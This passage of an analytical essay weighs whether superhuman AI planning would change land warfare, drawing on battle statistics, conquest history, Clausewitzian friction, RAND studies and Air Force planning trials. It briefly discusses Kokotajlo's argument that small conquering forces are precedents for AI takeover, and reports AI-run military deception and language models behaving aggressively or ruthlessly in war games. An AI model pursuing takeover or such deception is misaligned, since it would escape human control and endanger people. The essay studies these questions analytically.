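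Connable acknowledges that his coding involves subjective judgement. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly adds that his sources on some technologies are thinner than his sources on others, and that he found few detailed reports on drones. It also notes that the engagements involved only about 25 to 40 fighters a side. The data stop in 2022, before Russia and Ukraine began using small attack drones by the million. A record of what combat looks like also can't explain who wins. For example, both armies at 73 Easting had tanks, artillery and infantry.

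The publisher quotes praise from James Lacey, who expects AI to run military operations after 2030. Someone can consistently accept that 80 years of new technology changed ground combat slowly and still think that machines able to outthink generals would be different.

### Objections to the theory

Skill is hard to measure without looking at who won. Historians who know the result tend to credit the winner with better leadership and morale, so a study that uses their judgements will show that leadership and morale bring victory. Rotte and Schmidt used scores based on such judgements. Biddle and Long avoided the problem by relying on facts that predate the war, such as schooling, but those facts are only indirect evidence of how well armies fought.

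Biddle's answer is to define force employment by things an observer could record before the fighting, such as the depth of a defence, the share of the force held in reserve and how far the troops are spread out. In the 73 Easting simulation, he set the Iraqi mistakes himself and had the computer calculate the losses. That removes hindsight, but it is much harder to do for hundreds of real battles, and harder still before a war. Most Western officials expected Russia to overrun Ukraine quickly in 2022 because they misjudged the skill of both armies. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes Biddle's own concession that predictions based on force employment have a poor record and that none of the main theories of victory is empirically proven.

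Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, objected in a 2005 review that the modern system is too broad a category. The German stormtroops of 1918, the Soviet army of 1944 and the US Marines of 1991 all used some version of it but fought very differently. If nearly every successful army qualifies, the theory risks being circular, because an army may be classed as using the modern system only because it won.

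The reply is to treat the modern system as a scale, on which armies can rank higher or lower and do well on some parts and badly on others. Biddle moved in that direction in his later book *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), which places guerrillas and conventional armies on a single spectrum of methods. A scale makes the theory easier to test but less striking, since "armies that fight better tend to do better" is close to a truism unless someone specifies which methods matter and by how much.

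The theory in *Military Power* also covers only land warfare, and it leaves out guerrilla and nuclear conflict. The modern system's protective methods depend on ditches, woods and buildings, but surface ships and aircraft have few places to hide. Better sensors and longer-range missiles probably matter more at sea and in the air, and the evidence from infantry battles has little bearing on cyberattacks. Biddle never claimed otherwise. But a war over Taiwan would begin at sea and in the air, so the historical case against technological forecasts is weaker for that war than for a tank battle in Europe.

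### Conquests across large gaps

The battle collections contain few wars in which one side had far more knowledge and better technology than the other. Forecasters who want such cases usually go back to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The fullest argument from these cases is in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI. He wanted to know whether an AI system that began with a tiny share of the world's resources could take over the world. He argued that the conquerors had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not by a huge margin, and that they succeeded even though they knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled among themselves.

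Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He fought the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and then made them his allies. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and seized its ruler, but in June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out and killed several hundred Spaniards. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the next ruler. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards, tens of thousands of local allies and thirteen small warships built for the lake around the city. Even so, the siege took about three months.

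Francisco Pizarro's victory was more one-sided. In 1532, with 168 men, he ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, captured him and killed thousands of his followers, with almost no Spanish losses. An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had just won the civil war over the succession. Many of the peoples the Incas ruled joined the Spaniards.

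After critics, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption. Historians such as Matthew Restall would go further. His *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. In his account, the Spaniards were a small, well-armed part of a much larger coalition.

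In the third case, no epidemic helped the attackers. Between 1510 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal with forces of one or two thousand men, relying on ships, guns and local allies. He failed to take Aden in 1513. His targets were ports, however, and although the Portuguese dominated much of the Indian Ocean's trade, they never came close to conquering India.

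Kokotajlo also chose his cases because they had succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with the same kind of men and weapons as Cortés and led about 300 men inland, of whom only four survived. A list of every small expedition would show that a modest advantage sometimes led to conquest and often to disaster.

Still, the conquests involved something like a gap in planning. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken an empire by capturing its ruler, while Atahualpa had never heard of Mexico. The tactic depended on surprise and on an empire that took orders from one man. Within a few years the Incas were ambushing Spanish columns in mountain gorges, and they held out in a remote part of Peru until 1572. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, took up horses and kept the Spaniards out of most of their land for more than two centuries.

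The colonial wars of the nineteenth century had wider technological gaps. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed 11,000 of the Mahdi's followers and lost 49 men, according to Beckley. The Mahdists attacked machine guns across open ground in daylight, although some of their commanders had urged a night attack. Two years earlier at Adwa, an Ethiopian army with many modern rifles and far more men destroyed an Italian force that advanced in separated columns.

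Britain's conquest of India shows the value of organisation. Beckley points out that in 1850 Britain's economy was only half the size of India's, though its income per head was four times higher. Most of the soldiers who conquered India for Britain were Indians, whom the East India Company drilled in the European manner and paid more regularly than many local rulers did. The conquest took almost a century, from Plassey in 1757 to the annexation of the Punjab in 1849, so it is a good precedent for domination but not for quick victory.

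### A gap that no past war contained

None of the statistical studies measures planning ability. Some of its effect may be reflected in the figures for income or schooling. Biddle and Long, and Beckley, each leave more than half of the variation unexplained, and planning may account for some of that, along with luck, terrain and mistakes in the records. Nobody can extrapolate from these battles to a planner better than any human staff.

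Single cases give rougher evidence. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 involved perhaps the widest gap in command skill between two modern great powers, partly because Stalin had purged his officer corps. The Germans took about three million prisoners in six months, but then ran short of men, fuel and time, and lost the war. So a large advantage in skill can produce enormous victories against a badly led army, but the other side can survive them if it has enough space, people and factories.

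The literature therefore supports conditional predictions. One, drawn from 73 Easting, is that better weapons help mainly against armies that make mistakes, and nothing in the larger collections of battles overturns it. If better planning works by finding and exploiting an enemy's mistakes, it should help most against rigid or divided opponents, as it did for Pizarro. Connable's failed forecasts also lend some support to Biddle's view of who bears the burden of proof.

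The force employment finding doesn't set an upper limit on what a much better planner could do. Every army in the data had human commanders with similar memories and reading speeds, and a study of differences among them can't rule out a large effect from abilities outside that range. Biddle's theory gives methods such a large role that better ones could still matter a great deal, so sceptics can't claim it predicts a small effect from superhuman planning. Forecasters can't treat the conquistadors' victories as proof of a large effect, because smallpox and tens of thousands of allies also helped them win.

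## Friction and the limits of information

Even a planner better than any human staff would have to work with an army whose trucks break down and whose scouts make mistakes. Clausewitz first used the word friction for such troubles in September 1806, in a letter to his future wife. He complained that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and that his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was struggling against others' opinions. Two weeks later Napoleon destroyed that army at Jena and Auerstedt.

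*On War* uses "friction" for nearly everything that separates real war from war on paper. Clausewitz's example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey in four or five hours on a good road, but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then hilly country, worse roads and nightfall. An army constantly has this kind of trouble because any one of its soldiers can hold up the rest. The American air force theorist John Boyd thought this account incomplete. In pencilled notes that RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) quotes, he asked why a commander shouldn't also magnify the enemy's friction.

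Around the turn of this century, many American officers expected sensors and computers to remove much of the friction in war. Admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see everything of military significance in the combat zone (Geist and Blumenthal 2019, *Military Deception*). Barry Watts, one of Biddle's critics, had already examined such hopes in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996). He took much of his evidence from the Gulf War, where the side with the best technology won easily but still had plenty of friction. On the second and third nights of the bombing, low cloud spoiled more than half of the attacks by F-117 stealth aircraft. The Coalition began the war with two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

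Watts concluded that technology would not remove friction, partly because people can take in only so much and partly because no single person holds all the relevant knowledge. He also argued that the difference in friction between the two sides decides a war. He proposed measuring it by how long each side takes to decide and by how many options each still has open, which he called its "possibility space". Sceptics about AI often cite his conclusion that friction will persist but omit his argument about relative friction, which helps their opponents. A state with better AI can gain an advantage without eliminating friction if it suffers much less of it than its enemy.

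### What more computing would change

Watts drew up a list of eight sources of friction. The table uses six slightly broader ones.

| Source of friction | What more computing could change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown enemy | Combining reports from many sensors, and noticing patterns that analysts miss | Things no sensor recorded, things the enemy faked, and decisions the enemy hasn't made yet |
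| Unknown state of one's own forces | Tracking positions, fuel and ammunition automatically | Units that are out of contact or send wrong reports |
| Failed execution | Fewer staff errors, earlier repairs, quicker rerouting of supplies | Mud, broken bridges and the time it takes to drive somewhere |
| Danger and fatigue | Analysis that doesn't get worse on the third night without sleep | Fear and exhaustion among the people still at the front |
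| Chance | Plans with more fallbacks, and faster recovery | The accidents themselves |
| Political interference | Earlier warning of what a restriction will cost | The reasons for the restriction |

The forecasters' case is strongest for friction caused by fear and exhaustion. In a study published in 2005, Harris Lieberman and colleagues at a US Army laboratory tested soldiers from an elite unit during about 53 hours of simulated combat with very little sleep. The soldiers' attention, memory and reasoning declined more than they typically do in people who are drunk. During a gunfight with Iranian boats in July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software would probably not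 have misreported the data because of stress, though it would make other mistakes.

Better computing would reduce political friction least. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, hoping to provoke an Israeli attack that would split the Arab states from the Coalition. American generals thought the missiles militarily unimportant, but Washington made them divert aircraft to hunt the launchers because it needed to keep Israel out of the war. A better planner could have told the generals sooner what they would give up by diverting the aircraft, but it couldn't have removed the need to keep Israel out.

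### Small causes and large effects

Chance matters in war partly because small accidents often have large consequences. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argued that Clausewitz had understood why they do. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, and an analyst can solve the parts separately and add up the answers. Neither is true of war, because each side reacts to what the other has just done. A lost order or a delayed battalion can therefore change the decisions on both sides and, through them, the whole battle.

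Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stand for passion, chance and policy. The historian Beyerchen pointed out that physicists use almost the same device to demonstrate chaos. A pendulum released twice from nearly the same spot above three magnets follows a different path each time and may end up over a different magnet.

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) found similar behaviour in a very simple simulated battle. Two forces, Blue and Red, wear each other down at rates that depend on the size of the opposing force. A side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces passes a set threshold, and they arrive after a delay. A side that does badly enough withdraws and loses. Nothing in the model is random, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner.

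Starting with more troops did not always help Blue. In parts of the range of starting strengths, a few extra Blue troops could turn a victory into a defeat, and a few more could turn it back again. This happened because the extra troops changed the timing of decisions. A slightly stronger Blue force takes longer to reach the threshold at which it calls for reinforcements, so they arrive later. In the meantime Red may have reached a threshold of its own, and the two sides' decisions then fall in a different order for the rest of the battle.

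This matters for the simulation-based planning that Scale AI describes. Analysts usually admit that combat models can't predict the outcome of a war but trust them to show which of two options is better. According to the 1997 journal version of the RAND study, even that comparison requires a model in which more combat power never produces a worse result. In work for the Pentagon's 1997 defence review, a large model also failed this test, sometimes giving worse outcomes to the side with more capability.

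The finding is limited as evidence about real war, because real commanders have neither rigid thresholds nor fixed timetables. The reversals came from rigid thresholds and went away when the researchers fixed the timing of reinforcements in advance. Adding chance to a model can also smooth them out, but *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) showed that the effect depends heavily on where the randomness is added and how much of it there is. An AI planner could also run each plan thousands of times under slightly different conditions and choose one that does well in most of them, since averages over many runs stay useful long after chaos has made any single prediction worthless.

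The lasting difficulty is that better information extends a forecast only a little. In a chaotic system, errors keep doubling. If they double every *T* hours, an initial error *e* reaches an unacceptable size *E* after *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) hours. Making the initial picture a thousand times more accurate therefore adds only about ten doublings, which would be ten hours if the errors in a battle doubled every hour. Nobody has measured the doubling time for battles, and it presumably varies a great deal. Weather forecasters have gained about a day of useful warning per decade despite chaos, but an enemy, unlike the weather, can anticipate a forecast and change its plans.

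### Hiding from a superhuman analyst

The most direct study of these limits is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026). They asked what would still constrain armies if AI made human brainpower plentiful. They divided war into four contests and worked out which side of each this change would help: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. Their assessment, which they call preliminary, rests on reasoning and simple models, with no experiments on AI systems. In the contest between quantity and quality, they conclude that AI favours larger forces of cheaper machines.

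On hiding and finding, the report predicts that the fog of war will persist and perhaps thicken. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which describes the report at length, gives three reasons.

One limit is computational. Finding an enemy means fusing data, or combining what different sensors detect into one picture. Suppose 20 vehicles cross an area, and a radar, a drone and a satellite each record 20 blips. Software has to decide which blips belong to the same vehicle. The blips from two sensors can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet a method from the 1950s finds the best match in a fraction of a second. With all three sensors there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly as the number of vehicles grows.

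Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as a large sudoku. The "P versus NP" question is whether such a method exists. It was still open in late November 2026, although AI systems had just settled a related problem (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists, and the theorist Scott Aaronson has written that a proof of this feels close. Even a proof that one exists might not provide a method fast enough to use.

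The RAND researchers also argue that no intelligence can analyse information it doesn't have. In 1991, for example, no amount of thought about the two known nuclear sites would have revealed where the others were. Similarly, an enemy general who hasn't decided where to attack has left no evidence of the decision. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner makes the same argument about intelligence agencies and expects gaps in the data to keep causing surprises.

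Their third reason is that AI can also help the hider. Geist, who worked on both RAND pieces, had introduced the idea of "fog of war machines" with Blumenthal in 2019. These automated deception planners would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite was overhead, and let the enemy glimpse a few real units to make the rest harder to interpret. Deception in past wars was mostly the work of gifted amateurs, such as the British officers who persuaded Germany to expect the 1944 invasion at Calais. An army could now run deception continuously. The hider also starts with an advantage because it has complete data on its own forces, while the finder has only what it can observe.

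American officials say that the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

### Whether approximate answers are enough

The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it looks, because NP-hardness only rules out a guaranteed best answer to every case of a problem, and commanders don't need one. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A commander who wants to know whether there are tanks behind a hill can tolerate a much larger error.

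Geist and Blumenthal reply that approximate methods go wrong in particular ways, and that an enemy who learns what these are can arrange forces and decoys to trigger them. Route-finding is different because no opponent moves the cities to mislead the planner. But the enemy has to know how the finder's software works, which is difficult. Other RAND researchers found that tricks for making objects invisible to image-recognition software were hard to use in the field for this reason, and harder still against several kinds of sensor combined. They also noted that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide.

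Decoys are one of these, and they don't depend on computational difficulty. Suppose an army has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys. If the attacker's software classifies 90 percent of each correctly, it will flag 9 launchers and 9 decoys, and half of the strikes will be wasted. At 99 percent, the waste falls to about one strike in twelve. Better analysis therefore helps a great deal if the data contain some difference between a launcher and a decoy. If they contain none, every object has a 10 percent chance of being real no matter who does the analysis, and the attacker has to strike all 100 or get a closer look.

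In the 1991 Scud hunt, Coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile force, and crews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the semi-official study of the bombing, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Some Iraqi decoys were so good that an observer had to come within about 25 yards to tell them apart from launchers. Aircraft at the time could not get that close, but a small drone can, and an AI system that could direct thousands of drones would identify where a closer look was most useful. Nobody can analyse data they lack, but that limit does not settle how quickly they can collect more.

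Forecasters can also point out that many victims of surprise attacks had the data they needed. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) found that American officials had plenty of signs of a coming Japanese attack in 1941, buried among a much larger number of irrelevant or misleading ones. A system that read everything with constant attention might have connected these signs, but it might also have found many false patterns and raised frequent false alarms. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and expects AI beyond human ability to overturn strategic thought at once. Nobody knows how much a superhuman analyst could extract from ordinary data, and the answer probably differs from case to case. The amount of fuel reaching a division reveals a good deal about its plans, while a dictator's mood is harder to infer.

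Better deception doesn't necessarily help the weaker side either. The Allies used it in 1944 to support an attack. A state with much better AI could hide its preparations better than its rival could, draw its rival's scarce missiles towards decoys and start a war with complete surprise. The RAND team's findings are a good reason to doubt that a leader in AI will see everything, but they're weaker evidence that it can't win, since its rival would have even more trouble seeing.

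### Why knowledge stays scattered

The RAND team expects armies with very capable AI to keep using mission command, in which senior commanders set the goal and the units on the spot decide how to reach it. The team doesn't expect a single system to direct every unit, or swarms of machines to act on their own without a headquarters. Mission command exists partly because headquarters could never think fast enough to direct everyone, and AI might remove that reason. But a forward unit also knows things that headquarters doesn't, such as whether a particular ford is too deep, while headquarters knows about the enemy division 50 kilometres away. AI would make both of them cleverer, but they would still be in different places and see different things.

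On 2 April 2003, during the American invasion of Iraq, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion had to capture a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. The Americans called it Objective Peach, and it was one of the most important places in the campaign. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradleys. The invading army had more sensors than any before it, but Marcone told the journalist David Talbot, for *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), that nobody could tell him what was defending the bridge.

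His battalion took it anyway. That evening he received a report that one Iraqi brigade was moving south towards him. At about three in the morning, three brigades arrived from different directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 other armoured vehicles and at least 5,000 soldiers. Sensors find large, conventional forces like this most easily. The Americans beat them back with the help of better gunnery, thermal sights and air power.

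Marcone thought that someone above him might have known what was coming. Higher headquarters had good links and large screens, but units on the move had often outrun their radio relays, and some had to stop to download anything. Better analysis at headquarters would have done little for Marcone without a way to get it to him. Portable satellite terminals have since solved much of this problem, and an AI system could pick out the message a battalion most needs, but jamming can still disrupt the links. When a link can carry very little data, software at the front can send a short summary instead of video, but choosing what to report to headquarters is already a form of delegation to the software.

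H. R. McMaster, whose company had won so easily at 73 Easting, wrote *Crack in the Foundation* at the Army War College with Biddle as his adviser. *Crack in the Foundation* attacked the assumption that American forces would have "dominant knowledge" of future battlefields. McMaster feared that the Army would give up armour and reserves because it expected to see every threat first, and would then suffer badly when it didn't. The survival of Marcone's battalion supports his argument. It won with heavy tanks and well-trained crews, helped by Iraqi incompetence. Both the tanks and the training would have looked wasteful to someone who expected to know where the Iraqis were.

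### Friction that the systems create

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former naval officer, argues in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) that new information systems often move friction from the battlefield into the organisation. Headquarters staff have to keep databases up to date, reconcile programs that don't work together and argue over which map is right. This work diverts some of them from dealing with the enemy.

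Lindsay's cases suggest when information systems are worth the trouble. In 1940 Britain's Fighter Command combined radar, observers and telephones into a system that sent fighters to meet German bombers. It worked because the problem was fairly stable, with bombers coming from the same direction, and because everyone who handled a report followed the same procedures. In 2007 and 2008 Lindsay served with a special operations unit in western Iraq. The unit concentrated on raids because its systems were good at finding people to capture or kill. More data made it more efficient at raids, but the outcome in the province also depended heavily on tribal politics, which the systems did not record.

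AI can repeat this pattern. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues that new technology reduces some kinds of friction, amplifies others and may add new ones. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI command systems not only speed up thinking but also redistribute it between people and machines. Someone then has to know whether a person or a machine is responsible for noticing outdated assumptions. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb add that cheap machine predictions make good data and human judgement more valuable, and therefore more attractive targets.

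Much of this friction comes from people working around programs that don't fit together, and capable AI agents could rewrite those programs overnight. A system that ran most of an army by itself would also have fewer of the handovers that Lindsay describes. Human officers, however, misread a situation in different ways, so one often catches what another has missed. If every headquarters and drone relied on copies of the same model, a decoy that fooled one would probably fool them all until somebody noticed and retrained the model.

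## What superhuman planning could add

A state would gain something if its plans allowed for obstacles such as mud better than its enemy's did, even though planning can't get a truck through mud. Human staffs seldom have time to work out more than a few courses of action, while a machine can work out thousands. The forecasters expect the best of those to be better than any a staff would find.

### How a machine plans

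*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps. A staff analyses the mission, draws up courses of action, plays each one through against the enemy's likely moves, and picks one. A machine can do the same, then alter the plans that scored well and play them through again.

Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, built a clear example for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Sixteen enemy platoons advance by road across Rådmansö, north-east of Stockholm, and the program decides where a defending force should wait for them, choosing among 14 places. Sixteen defending platoons could take up about 2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The program simulates 256 varied ones, makes new ones by moving a platoon or by mixing two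 good arrangements, and keeps dropping the worst. For ten platoons it settles on an answer after about 4,500 simulations, in under eight minutes. It scores each arrangement by

score = 1.1 × *R* − 0.2 × *B*,

where *R* is the enemy's remaining strength and *B* the defender's. Lower is better, so stopping the enemy counts for much more than saving one's own troops.

The program found that seven platoons could stop the sixteen. It sorted its seven-platoon plans into 51 groups of similar plans, and only two groups contained a winning plan, so a staff that compared three plans would probably have missed the winning ones.

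Each step can also go wrong. The program can only put platoons in those 14 places, so it will never suggest blowing up a bridge. The simulated enemy stays on its roads no matter how badly the fighting goes, and terrain and weather have no effect. The simulation calculates losses from US Army staff college tables. A real commander who lost the leading platoons would probably try another road, and seven defenders might then be far too few.

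Attempts to score military success have failed before. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that planners who maximise enemy casualties or captured ground risk repeating the errors of attrition warfare. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary who measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead.

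Searching harder makes errors in the simulator more dangerous. Every simulator scores some plans too high, and a program that takes the top score tends to pick one of those. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve. On average, the best-looking of three plans will then seem 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand will seem 3.2 better. If plans do differ in quality, searching helps, but when the errors are as large as the real differences, only half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is real. Going from a thousand plans to a million would raise that lead by only about half, so past a certain point a more accurate simulator helps more than a faster computer.

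When an enemy hides information, the planner has to guess which enemy plan to simulate. Programs can perform well despite hidden information, and have beaten professionals at poker, partly by varying their play so that opponents can't exploit it. But a poker deck has a known set of 52 cards, and nobody can give a military planner a complete list of what the enemy might have.

### The Air Force's planning trials

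The most direct comparisons of human and machine planners come from three trials, called DASH, that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams built tools for one narrow planning job in about two weeks, and military operators worked on simulated problems. In DASH 1, operators with the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, and Breaking Defense reported that the machines made errors about as often as people did.

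In DASH 2, staff and AI tools planned strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. The tools were far faster, but some of their plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for the weather. The Department of War said the tools were as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

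The most quoted result is from DASH 3, that autumn. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human ones.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, explained why the gap between the tools and the human planners was so wide. The organisers deliberately gave unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, to people who mostly knew air operations. One of the planners was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best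 tool had cleaned and reformatted all the data for it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

An experienced staff working in its own field would surely do better than 48 percent. But people in war regularly face unfamiliar problems while tired, and software can remove ordinary friction such as forgetting a missile's range.

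The larger limitation is that the evaluators judged whether a plan was workable without testing it against an enemy, and a plan free of errors can still lose. The trials are good evidence that machines make fewer staff mistakes, but they provide almost no evidence about whether machines have better ideas.

The 2026 trials haven't yet filled that gap. In May the Air Force linked tools from different companies that identified objects, matched weapons to them and drew up options. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes an officer as saying the team finished five or six taskings in the time one used to take, but the full analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a later trial turned towards game theory and problems without a perfect answer, but gives no performance figures. Park and colleagues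 think outsiders can't judge how mature the technology is, because armies may be keeping better systems secret.

### Plans that meet resistance

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested plans against an opponent that reacts. Language models planned an air attack in which bombers, supported by fighters, had to destroy a command centre behind several layers of air defence. The researchers ran the plans in a simulator against different defenders. One followed fixed rules, and another used GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, to make its decisions. The strongest used a small model trained on the simulator's records to predict where the attackers would go next. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

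| Model that wrote the plans | Scenario | Fixed rules | General-purpose model | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |

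The choice of opponent changed which model's plans looked better, so a commander who rehearsed against the wrong enemy would have confidently picked the wrong plan. In the easy scenario, Qwen's plans succeeded 67 percent of the time against the general-purpose model, compared with 53 percent for DeepSeek's. Against the trained predictor, Qwen's plans almost always failed, while DeepSeek's succeeded 44 percent of the time.

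A partly accurate model of the enemy could be worse than none. When the researchers trained the predictor in the standard way, without telling it to concentrate on the bombers, four of seven sample attack plans succeeded more often against a defender using it than against one that made no predictions. The increase was large for two of them, from 62 to 90 percent and from 66 to 80 percent. The researchers suspect that decoys misled the predictor.

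In the same experiments, splitting the work among several AI agents, one to find routes, one to assess them and one to coordinate the aircraft, raised success from 72 to 86 percent against the fixed rules and cut aircraft losses by about 40 percent. Human experts ranked the seven sample plans in the same order as the simulator, except that they swapped the top two. The attackers had to follow their plans to the end without adjusting them, so the tests leave out whatever a machine might gain by replanning in flight. However, the simulated battles took place on a flat map and lasted at most 20 seconds.

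Other studies put language models into strategic games, but many examine how the models behave rather than whether they win. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, measures legal and moral risk. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) rated the wargame agent it tested as at an early stage of strategic reasoning, but that agent's model is now well out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reports that frontier models showed sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises.

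That paper also recounts two earlier findings that matter for planning. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive and failed to account for differences between opponents. In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 model decisions in a repeated game of trust and betrayal and found that each company's models had a consistent style. Google's were ruthless, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when that was disastrous. An enemy who knew which company's model wrote the plans could use its style to help predict them.

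### How much material skill can replace

A state with superhuman plans may still be short of troops or weapons. Chess gives a careful measure of how far skill makes up for such a shortage, because a strong program can start a game with pieces missing.

Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points. A side that starts without its queen has 30, so its opponent has 1.3 times as much material, which decides the game if the players are equally strong.

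Around 2015, the best chess program could give up a knight and still roughly break even with grandmasters in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. The open-source program Leela now has versions trained to start without particular pieces. The developers' *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that it beats grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games after giving up a rook. When it gives up its queen in blitz, a human has to be close to international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes the record of a grandmaster who played 33 one-minute games against Leela without its queen, winning 9, losing 12 and drawing 12.

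Leela makes up for missing material by making the game hard for humans. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman explains that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In his tests, programs trained for such games played them far better than ordinary engines, which assume that the opponent will find the best reply. So Leela's skill replaces material largely through the opponent's mistakes, much as American technology did at 73 Easting. More thinking time seems to help humans more in these games than in ordinary chess.

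No general has Leela's advantages. It has complete information about the position, its moves are always carried out exactly, and its opponents can't refuse to play or introduce a new kind of piece. By December 2025 its odds versions had also played more than a million games, nearly all from a handful of starting positions.

On the other hand, war offers far more choices than chess, which should leave more room for skill. An advantage of 1.3 to 1 is also much less decisive in war than in chess. In Normandy the 82nd Airborne outperformed a neighbouring division that had about twice its troops and artillery, so performance can differ that much even among human forces. The chess results make it plausible that superhuman skill could offset a substantial disadvantage in material, but we can't infer from them how large a disadvantage it could offset in war.

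The figures also come from a specialised program. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobby project, rates general-purpose models. The best in late 2026 was a version of Gemini 4, rated about 2240 on the scale of the chess site Lichess after only 13 games, which is the level of a strong club player. A general-purpose model that needed to win at chess could run a chess engine, but it couldn't do the same for a war, because engines depend on an exact simulation of the game and nobody has one for war.

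### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

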